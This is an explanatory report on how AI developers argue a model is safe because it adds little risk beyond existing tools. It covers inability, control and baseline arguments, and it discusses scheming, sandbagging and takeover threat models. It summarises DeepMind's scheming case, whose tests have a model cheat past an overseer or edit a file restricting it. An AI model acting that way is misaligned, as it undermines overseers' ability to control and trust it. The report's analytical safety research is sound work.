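# Marginal uplift and counterfactual availability: arguing that an AI model is safe because it adds little to existing risk

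## From "the model cannot" to "the model adds little"

The marginal-uplift argument for releasing an AI model is that, even if the model can help with something dangerous, it adds too little to what people can already do to matter. The related counterfactual-availability argument is that withholding or restricting the model would change little, because people can get equivalent help elsewhere. Both apply to dangers that are older than AI, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both also tend to be fallbacks for a simpler defence, that the model cannot do the dangerous thing at all.

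Developers increasingly set out such defences in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, the evidence for it and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so the case must conclude that the system is safe enough, not just that the company followed a standard or ran the latest tests. The scope must state the conditions under which that conclusion holds.

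AI safety cases are less thorough than those in the older industries that developed the practice. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in those industries begin the safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until the machine is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout that process, and test flights are one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers mostly write their safety cases after training and rely on tests for nearly all of the argument.

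### How an inability argument works

A developer making an inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards (the refusals, filters, access limits and security measures that prevent its misuse or theft). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard steps. The developer names an unacceptable outcome, such as terrorists building a biological weapon with the model's help. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, lists the strategies a user or the model itself could use to cause that outcome. Nobody wants to test these strategies directly, so the team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that any model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it could not cause the harm even if anyone could download its weights (its trained parameters).

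This argument is weakest where it relies on the model failing a test. Proving that a model lacks a dangerous skill is much harder than proving that it has one, which takes a single demonstration. A better prompt or better tools might have brought the skill out, and an advanced model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The argument therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. Clymer and colleagues want developers to train the model further on human demonstrations of the tasks it should fail before concluding that it can't do them. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people it imitates. Because every red team misses something, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety in which the model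 also fails easier versions of the task.

### DeepMind's case and its review

Google DeepMind published an inability case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A group of outside safety engineers and AI researchers later reviewed the case in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They quote its top claim as "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if the model were misaligned.

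DeepMind supports the claim with two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its own deployment. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises hold, the model cannot do severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

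The evidence for the second premise is behavioural and comes from DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating if an overseer doesn't catch it. In a typical awareness challenge, the model has to notice that a configuration file restricts what it can do, and edit the file. The testers allowed fifty attempts at each challenge and ran the model inside a scaffold, software that prompts it to reason in steps and reflect. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven awareness challenges, and it failed every attempt at eight of the awareness challenges. On two stealth challenges it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, similar to human performance, so most of the support for the premise comes from the awareness results.

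Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on the review. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its structure. But they found that the tests only moderately support the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on these tasks, and only weakly support the claim the case needs, that the model lacks the abilities in deployment. One reason is that a deployed model has memory, tools, instructions and access rights, which can give it awareness it could not have worked out alone. The reviewers describe DeepMind as testing the model in isolation, which is a little harsh because the tests did use a scaffold, though a test scaffold is very different from a company's live systems.

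The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, an erroneous software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it, and a saboteur's change might do the same. Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, a billion dollars in losses, but one counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the premise, and better tests of the model would not resolve that doubt.

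### Why the argument lapses

Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time, because customers often want the skills that the model must lack. Situational awareness makes an agent useful, and a grasp of what other people believe, which deception requires, makes for a better chatbot. As Barrett and colleagues observe, the developer is therefore working to build the abilities that would invalidate its own safety case. DeepMind extended its case only to "immediate successors" within four months. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence, which developers can gather now, but rate their scalability as weak because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities as well. Once a model passes the proxy tasks, the argument loses its main premise, and the developer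 can look for either a harder task that still tracks the harm or a different argument.

### What can take its place

Clymer and colleagues explain the alternatives with the example of a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. If the robber is a capable adult, the owner can make a control argument by pointing out that the robber is in jail. For an AI model, this means showing that the safeguards work. The owner can also make a trustworthiness argument, that this person does not steal. For a model, this means showing that it will behave well even where it could do harm. The last argument is deference, in which the owner relies on the word of a credible security chief. In the AI version, the chief is another AI system, which must first be shown to be credible.

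Developers also argue that a model is safe because it adds little to existing risk. This argument is missing from the list above and is the subject of this report. In the museum analogy, the robber is able, free and dishonest, but the door has stood open for years, so one more visitor makes no real difference.

Arguing that a model adds little risk is appealing because it seems to require less than other safety arguments. Control arguments require the developer to keep the weights secure, but developers of open-weight models deliberately let anyone download them. Trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems probably need research that nobody has yet done. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the current version of the argument, which is that an open model adds minimal net risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.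 It also concedes that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against those alternatives, so developers may claim that a model adds little risk more often than they test whether it does.

### Four terms

Absolute risk is the total risk, from one model or from all AI systems together, with nothing subtracted for what already exists. Older industries often set limits on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit stays the same even if a competitor's aircraft are less safe.

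A baseline is the state of the world, set of tools or other model that the developer compares the new model with. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with the model and that baseline. For example, if the yearly chance of a certain attack is 2% without the model and 2.5% with it, the absolute risk is 2.5% and the marginal risk is half a percentage point. This is also a 25% increase, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an amount of harm and never as a proportion, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

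Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the baseline tools. Researchers usually measure it with a controlled trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes these trials as comparing a group that works with the model to a group that works with existing resources such as internet search. Uplift differs from marginal risk because it concerns skill rather than harm. A model might double novices' success at a laboratory step and add almost no risk, if that step was never the obstacle for attackers.

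*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reason for comparing a model's risk with a baseline instead of estimating the total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data from which to estimate the total, but a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. This argument is convincing for a trial with two groups of people, but less so for harm in the world, where someone still has to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate how likely each step of an attack would be without a language model, then adds the model's effect.

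### Comparison was there from the start

The idea of a dangerous capability included giving more help than a web search early on, so developers did not turn to comparison only when their models became too capable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks typically compare a model's output, implicitly or explicitly, with what the internet already offers.

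The *Gemini 2.5* report uses a partly comparative argument to support what reads like a claim of inability, that the model has not reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model offered "incremental uplift over what is readily available through open source search alone", but did not consistently get a user through the key bottleneck stages. The same paragraph adds a second baseline, the company's own earlier model, by stating that many of the outputs were already obtainable from Gemini 2.0.

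The published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks also relies on an uplift test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a system does not significantly increase cyber risk because its capabilities are limited. The developer picks an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then tests whether the model makes that person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up.

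Industry practice also relies on comparison. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes simulated attacks that novices attempt with and without a model. It also describes a method that takes fewer resources, in which a developer shows that a new model scores below an older one it has already judged safe. Comparison with existing tools also helps companies decide which dangers their safety policies should cover. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes such policies as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

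Clymer and colleagues' definition of causing a catastrophe also involves a comparison. A developer's AI systems cause a catastrophe if it happens and would have been unlikely to happen without the systems' direct involvement. Read literally, this means the systems would not count as causing a catastrophe if a rival's model would have served the attacker just as well.

Scheming has no earlier level of risk to subtract, because no AI agent could sabotage companies before they had AI agents on their networks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes the same point about loss-of-control scenarios generally. DeepMind's scheming case compares the model's stealth with people's, but it does not subtract the risk that people pose. Arguments from small marginal risk therefore apply mostly to misuse, because attackers existed before the models did.

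### A claim about the model and the world

When a developer stops saying "the model cannot" and says "the model adds little", its central claim is no longer only about what one model can do. A pure inability argument covers any realistic setting, and the developer can gather most of the evidence by testing its own model. Real cases are less pure. DeepMind's relied on human oversight inside the company, and Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether to call it an inability or a control argument, but its central claim was still about what one model could do.

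A comparative argument depends partly on what people can do without the model. The developer needs to know what a novice can achieve with a search engine, what other models will tell that novice, and how good those models' safeguards are. Tests of its own model can't provide this information. The marginal risk can also change while the model stays the same. If another company releases an equally helpful model and the developer counts it in the baseline, the first model's marginal risk falls, even though an attacker now has two sources of help instead of one. If websites took down the most dangerous pages, the model's uplift over a web search would rise.

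## What the two arguments claim and what each must prove

The marginal-uplift and counterfactual-availability arguments both lead to the conclusion that a release makes little difference, and developers often treat them as one argument. But they have different premises, and evidence for one may not support the other.

### The premises

A developer making the marginal-uplift argument has to defend four premises:

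1. Under a named baseline, a certain harm has a certain level of risk.
2. Releasing the model raises that risk by no more than a certain amount.
3. That amount is below a limit the developer has stated.
4. An increase below the limit is acceptable.

Premise 2 is harder to defend than it looks because it is a claim about harm, while the usual evidence, from uplift trials, measures skill. The developer still has to make a case about how many people would attempt an attack, whether a lack of skill has been stopping them, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Premise 4 is a value judgement, so testing a model cannot settle it.

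The developer should also fix the limit in premise 3 before estimating what the model adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. In its example of a limit, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer has to estimate the baseline before it can choose a sensible limit, and must not change the limit after seeing its own model's results.

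The counterfactual-availability argument needs a different set of premises:

1. Another source offers equivalent help with the same harm.
2. The people who might cause the harm can use that source, and would use it if the developer withheld its model.
3. The source will stay available for as long as withholding the model could matter.
4. Withholding or restricting the model would therefore prevent little harm.
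5. A developer need not take a precaution that prevents little harm.

A developer can test premise 1 by running both models on the same tasks. Premise 2 is about attackers' behavior, and it fails if they don't know about the other source or find it hard to switch. Premise 3 is a forecast, which is fairly reliable when the other source is an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. It is much less reliable for a rival's hosted model, since the rival could add a filter at any time.

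Equivalence can also change after release, since two models with the same test scores may become very different once people modify one of them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm an open model could do later, because users can train it further and weaken its safety protections.

Companies tend to state the argument in a shorter form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, which lets the company consider how capable and how well protected other public models are. Under the policy, if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Similar capability supports premise 1, and weak mitigations support the part of premise 2 about whether attackers can use the other model. The quoted sentence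 leaves open whether attackers would use that model and whether it will stay available, so its conclusion depends on assumptions about both.

The two arguments can give different results for the same model. Suppose, as an invented example, that an amateur has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with a search engine and a 10% chance with either a rival's model or the new model. A marginal-uplift argument that uses the search engine as its baseline fails, because the new model gives a large uplift over it. The counterfactual-availability argument may still succeed, because the new model gives no uplift over the rival's. Now suppose instead that the new model raises the chance only from 2% to 2.1%, and that no other source raises it even that much. The marginal-uplift argument then looks good, but the counterfactual-availability argument fails at its first premise.

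The two arguments become more similar if the developer counts rival models as part of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether they do. A reader who sees only the words "low marginal risk" can't tell which argument the developer is making.

### The formula and an example

The marginal risk of a release is a subtraction:

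marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(baseline)

R stands for the expected harm over some period, such as a year. Both terms describe the whole world, including attackers, defenders and every other tool they have. Ziosi and colleagues explain that engineers in older industries more often distinguish a system's inherent risk, before any mitigations, from its residual risk, after them. The first term of the formula should use residual risk, with safeguards only as effective as they will be in practice. For an open-weight model, that means assuming some users will remove the safeguards.

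*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates R for a type of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An AI model can change any of these factors.

Two hypothetical types of attack are each attempted 100 times a year, and the model makes every attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

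| | Success rate, baseline | Success rate with the model | Expected events a year, baseline | Expected events a year with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Attack B | 0.001% | 0.0015% | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

A developer could truthfully report a 50% increase for both attacks, although that means one extra event every 20 years for attack A and one every 2,000 years for attack B. This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A percentage can also make a large increase look small. If criminals already carry out 10,000 successful frauds a year, a model that raises that number by 5% adds 500 frauds a year.

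Counting events is still not enough, because some events are much worse than others. If attack A kills 20 people and attack B kills 100,000, the model adds one expected death a year through attack A and 50 through attack B. The increase for attack B is fifty times larger when measured in deaths, although it is a hundred times smaller when measured in events. A limit on marginal risk should therefore use a unit of harm, such as deaths or dollars.

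The example also assumes that the model's help doesn't change the number of attempts, which can understate the marginal risk. Suppose the help leads more people to try attack A, and attempts rise from 100 to 150. Expected events then rise to 0.225 a year, and the marginal risk is 0.125 instead of 0.05. A trial that measured only the success rate would miss more than half of the increase. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks its experts to consider this effect separately, because a model both lets existing attackers make more attempts and draws in less skilled ones.

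A modeller can also avoid guessing how many attackers will adopt AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI with one in which every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. This comparison is a reasonable way to find out what AI adds to the risk of, say, ransomware attacks on small businesses. It does not measure the marginal risk of one company's release, because much of the added risk would remain if the company released nothing.

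### The case for comparing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) makes the best case for comparative reasoning. It discusses open-weight models, but most of its reasoning applies to any release. Its 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that build or host open-weight models.

Comparing a model with what is already available keeps regulators from blaming it for harm that would exist without it. An open language model can produce accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but people can also find such information on the internet. Someone who looks only at the model's answers will call it dangerous, even though a web search may turn up the same information. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement over open models comes from people making different comparisons without saying so. If attackers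 can find the information with a web search, banning the model deprives legitimate users of it without making an attack any harder.

The same reasoning can count against developers of closed models. A company that offers its model only through its own servers may say this is safer than publishing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues reply that someone has to check how well the company's safeguards work, since users have found ways around them.

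Comparison also directs effort to where it changes outcomes. Email services and operating systems already try to catch phishing messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If those filters stop most AI-written messages, improving them may do more good than restricting the model. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main obstacle for an attacker. If so, a government might achieve more by controlling purchases of raw materials and DNA synthesisers. These judgments are empirical and could be wrong, but an analyst can't make them without asking what obstacles attackers already face.

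Finally, Williams and colleagues give the practical reason that a comparison may be easier to estimate than a total. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which an organisation replaces an existing process with an AI system. The organisation often cannot check whether either one gets the right answer, because the outcomes arrive late or never, or because checking costs too much, but it can still compare the two.

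This last advantage is smaller than it sounds. When an AI system replaces an old process, the buyer mainly needs to know which of the two is worse. But a new model exists alongside the internet and rival models, so its developer also needs to know how big the difference is.

The size of the marginal risk is difficult to estimate for the same reasons that the total is. In the example above, a trial could in principle measure the 1.5-fold uplift, but the developer would also need the number of attempts to calculate how many extra events to expect. If that number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the marginal risk from attack A could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5 events a year. The relative uplift is easy to estimate, but it is the wrong quantity for setting a limit. Comparison works best when the model adds nothing to the chance of success and doesn't attract new attackers, because the marginal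 risk is then zero however many attacks people attempt.

How well anyone can estimate the baseline depends on the harm. To test the baseline figures for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result suggests that the figures were more than guesswork, though one reviewer is not much evidence. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper bound on the baseline.

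### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for the comparison, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst works through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models, including how common and how harmful the misuse already is.
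3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The model may only duplicate an existing risk, or existing defences may already deal with what it adds. It may also create a new risk or overwhelm those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defenders will adapt, and they may use AI to do it.
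6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

Steps 2 and 3 give the formula's baseline term, and step 4 is the subtraction. Step 5 is the least obvious and probably the easiest to abuse. It is right to count defences that people will actually build, but a developer can make almost any risk look small by assuming that defenders will act quickly and competently.

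Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. One was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. Defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk low.

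They made that judgement in February 2024 on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. A developer releasing a far more capable model can't rely on that judgement without showing that both assumptions still hold.

The other case was sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Here too, the harm predated the models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with simpler techniques. Yet Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk of open models to be considerable, because users could adapt a model to produce images of a particular person, and non-experts could then easily use the adapted model. Some of the models ran on a phone, so containing them was impractical. It was better to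 target the distribution of the adapted models and the images.

This second case shows why a developer can't establish that marginal uplift is low just by pointing out that a harm already exists, since a model can add a large risk even when the existing risk is already large.

### What the earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to grade earlier research. They picked one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. Most of the seven described the threat clearly, and the gaps were mainly in the baseline and the comparison. For evidence of marginal risk, the step that matters most, they gave four studies no credit and two partial credit.

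A 2023 study of phishing showed that language models could help low-skilled criminals write personalised emails, but it did not examine whether the messages would get past the protections in email services. A study of disinformation found that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not examine whether the propaganda would persuade anyone or how much it would cost to distribute through fake accounts. Kapoor and colleagues expected distribution to cost more than writing. A study of pandemic viruses made no comparison with what a reader could find online and did not discuss controls on buying materials.

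The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. It measured a baseline, finding that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined. It also traced most of the generated images to one family of open models, explained why watermarks had failed, and discussed possible defences and their weaknesses. Such an analysis was therefore feasible in 2023, at least for a harm that was already happening and leaving evidence.

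These grades are limited evidence, because the sample is only seven studies, the reviewers chose them, and several never set out to compare open models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk. Such a study is equally insufficient to show that they don't, so a developer who cites the review as evidence of low marginal risk is mistaking the lack of a measurement for a finding of no added risk.

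The procedure's designers acknowledge that it covers only risks someone has already thought of, and that it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative.

### Risks with nothing to subtract

There was a principled reason to leave out AI takeover. Takeover, like scheming, has no earlier level of risk to subtract. For the first developer to create such a danger, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

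The difficulty is that the next developer can count the first one's system as part of the baseline. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that this should not help the next developer much, because there are only three to ten frontier developers and one developer's marginal risk should therefore be only three to ten times lower than the total. This arithmetic is about right for small risks. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is just under 3%, and removing one developer lowers it by about one percentage point.

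A commenter objected with a case in which each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%, and without one of the developers it would still be 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. All three developers can truthfully say this. The arithmetic is correct, but the case makes marginal risk look like a worse guide to action, because each developer's contribution appears smaller as the catastrophe becomes more certain. The calculation also assumes independence, and Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped systems might make one another more dangerous.

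*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers whether the baseline should include the risk expected from competitors' future models, and warns that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For loss of control, the only baseline risk to subtract comes from what other developers have done or may do.

### Who has to prove what

A developer making an inability argument reports that it looked hard for a capability and did not find it. To make a marginal-uplift argument, it has to show that the difference the model makes is small, which requires good measurements both with and without the model. A direct trial would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to tell a success rate of 0.10% from one of 0.15% under the usual statistical standards. Developers therefore measure easier tasks with higher success rates, and have to argue from those to the real attack.

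In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how claiming "no worse than baseline" changes the kind of reasoning a safety case uses. A traditional safety case works largely by deduction, from a specification and a list of hazards down to tests of each part. A developer who claims "no worse than baseline" has to rely more on induction and statistics. Lee and colleagues add that nobody may ever have certified the baseline as safe. An AI system that does no worse than an existing process inherits any faults in that process.

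The two arguments also differ in who bears the burden of proof. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe enough, so a gap in the evidence counts against release. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund research into marginal risk, and to consider further policy interventions once the uncertainty has fallen and if the risk proves significant. Until then, missing evidence is a reason not to restrict models. Someone who accepts every fact in their review could therefore hold back a model or release it, depending on who they think bears the burden.

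## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

A claim that a model adds little risk can't be assessed unless the developer says what it compared the model with. Williams and colleagues list four kinds of baseline: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier time, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had already warned in 2024 that the right baseline was unclear. It could exclude current AI systems, include only competitors' systems, or include the company's own systems too. Developers have since chosen different baselines, and the choice can determine whether a model needs safeguards.

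Suppose a developer tests novices on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and 20% of them succeed when they use the new model with its safeguards switched off. The developer has promised to put safeguards on any model that raises the success rate by more than five percentage points.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Added by the new model | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|
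| No tools | 1% | 19 points | Yes |
| Internet search, AI answers off | 6% | 14 points | Yes |
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 15 points | Yes |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 8% | 12 points | Yes |
| Developer's own last model, safeguards off | 16% | 4 points | No |
| Best closed model, safeguards off | 22% | −2 points | No |
| Best closed model, as the public gets it | 10% | 10 points | Yes |
| Best open-weight model | 14% | 6 points | Yes |

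The new model is the same in every row.

### People and search engines

Comparing people who use the model with equally able people who have no tools at all exaggerates what the model adds, because nobody planning an attack would work from memory. Critics who want a striking number have a reason to choose this baseline.

Some evaluators instead compare the model's own score with an expert's. This shows whether the model matches a specialist's knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge a novice could use. A developer whose model scores below the experts may prefer this comparison, even though a model well below expert level can still help a novice a lot. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines need more rigour and transparency for comparisons between people and models to be meaningful, and provide a reporting checklist. In the example, the 1% might easily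 have been 4% if the developer had recruited biology graduates.

Internet search is a fairer baseline, since an attacker would certainly have it. But search keeps changing. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so the people running a trial have to decide whether to switch those answers off. If their report mentions only "internet search", readers can't tell whether participants saw them.

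If the baseline is a search engine with AI answers turned off, the uplift attributed to a new model includes help that older chatbots could already give. Developers could easily show little uplift over this baseline when their models were barely more useful than a search engine. That is much harder now, and a company catching up with its rivals has the most reason to object to the baseline.

### A fixed date

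A developer can also use all the tools available in a certain year as the baseline. Everything AI has added since then counts towards the model's uplift, whoever built it first, so a rival's release can't make the new model look safer. People who worry about total risk therefore tend to want a fixed date. A fixed date also puts little extra burden on a company that would have built strong safeguards anyway.

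A baseline set at a fixed date does not show how much good a precaution would do. If attackers can already get the same help from an open-weight model, the 15-point gain over 2021 is real, but withholding the new model would not reverse it.

A baseline fixed at a past date also becomes harder to test against every year. Nobody can give volunteers the web as it was in 2021, and volunteers who have used chatbots for years bring what they learned from them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* bases its estimates on historical records, which have the same problem. Incidents from 2026 are much less useful for estimating the baseline, because some of the attackers probably had help from AI.

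The choice of year matters too. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2021 baseline excludes both, while a baseline of the best models of 2023 includes them.

### The developer's own last model

The developer's earlier model is probably the easiest baseline to use well, because the developer has both models, can switch off the safeguards on each, and can run identical tests on them. Williams and colleagues give the example of the British government's AI Security Institute, which evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one.

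Comparing a new model with the company's previous one doesn't show whether the previous one was safe. It also favours companies that release often, because each small increase in risk can stay under the limit however large the total becomes. And it treats the risk from the earlier release as fixed, although a company can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

A further problem with the 16% in the table is that the public never got that much help from the last model if it had safeguards. Releasing the new model without safeguards could therefore add far more to what people can do than the 4 points it adds to what the company's technology can do.

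### The best model elsewhere

The same problem is worse when the baseline is a rival's closed model. Novices can use only the public version of that model, which has safeguards, and 10% of them succeed with it. An unprotected release of the new model would double that share. Comparing the two models with their safeguards off makes the new one seem harmless, because it is slightly less helpful than the rival's. A developer deciding whether its own model needs safeguards should therefore compare the unprotected model with what people can get elsewhere.

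It is hard to find out how capable other companies' models are and how well they are safeguarded. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may keep their safeguards confidential, and that their public statements may rest on tests that aren't comparable or may exaggerate what a model can do. Companies just behind the leader have the most to gain from this baseline, while the leader can't use it because no other company has a model as capable.

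The best open-weight model is a more reliable baseline. A developer can download it and test it with the safeguards removed, and because nobody can recall the copies, this baseline can rise but hardly ever fall. However, using it can lead a developer to overlook the cost and skill needed to run a large model, which Williams and colleagues think may deter some attackers from switching from a closed model to an open one.

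In the table, the new model is 6 points above the best open-weight model, just over the limit. If someone published an open-weight model next month that helped 16% of novices succeed, the new model would no longer need safeguards under the developer's rule, even though it had not changed. So a developer whose closed model is slightly ahead of the open ones has a reason to prefer this baseline, and even to wait for the next open release before running the comparison.

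### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, sorts baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. The term is loose, since such a baseline may still include GPT-4. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The first four rows of the table are roughly pre-AI and the last four are post-AI.

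Alaga and Chen found the inconsistency by reviewing developers' safety policies. They worry mainly about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each new model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, become more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

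The first recommendation would take almost no effort and would remove a lot of confusion. The last is much harder for one developer to follow, because the aggregate also depends on every other developer.

Labeling a baseline "pre-AI" or "post-AI" would still be imprecise, since the post-AI rows of the table give results from −2 to 10 points. Alaga and Chen's definition narrows this range if "available" means available to the public. Assuming that the developer's last model had safeguards, the most risk-enabling model that novices can get is the open-weight one, so the result is 6 points. A developer applying the definition this way could not pick its own last model as the baseline just because the result was more convenient.

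Ziosi and colleagues see the lack of a shared baseline as a problem particular to frontier AI. Two companies could test equally capable models in the same month and both report a low marginal risk, even though they measured it against different baselines.

### Thresholds with a fixed comparison

The baselines with the most practical effect are those in the companies' own safety policies. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve policies.

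OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most clearly dated baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if, relative to that baseline, it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model.

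The threshold gives a precise baseline year but not a precise amount of help. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, fairly objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A company that sets the baseline but not the limit can still decide afterwards how much uplift is "meaningful".

OpenAI also uses 2021 as its example when deciding which dangers to track at all. One of its criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps them as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

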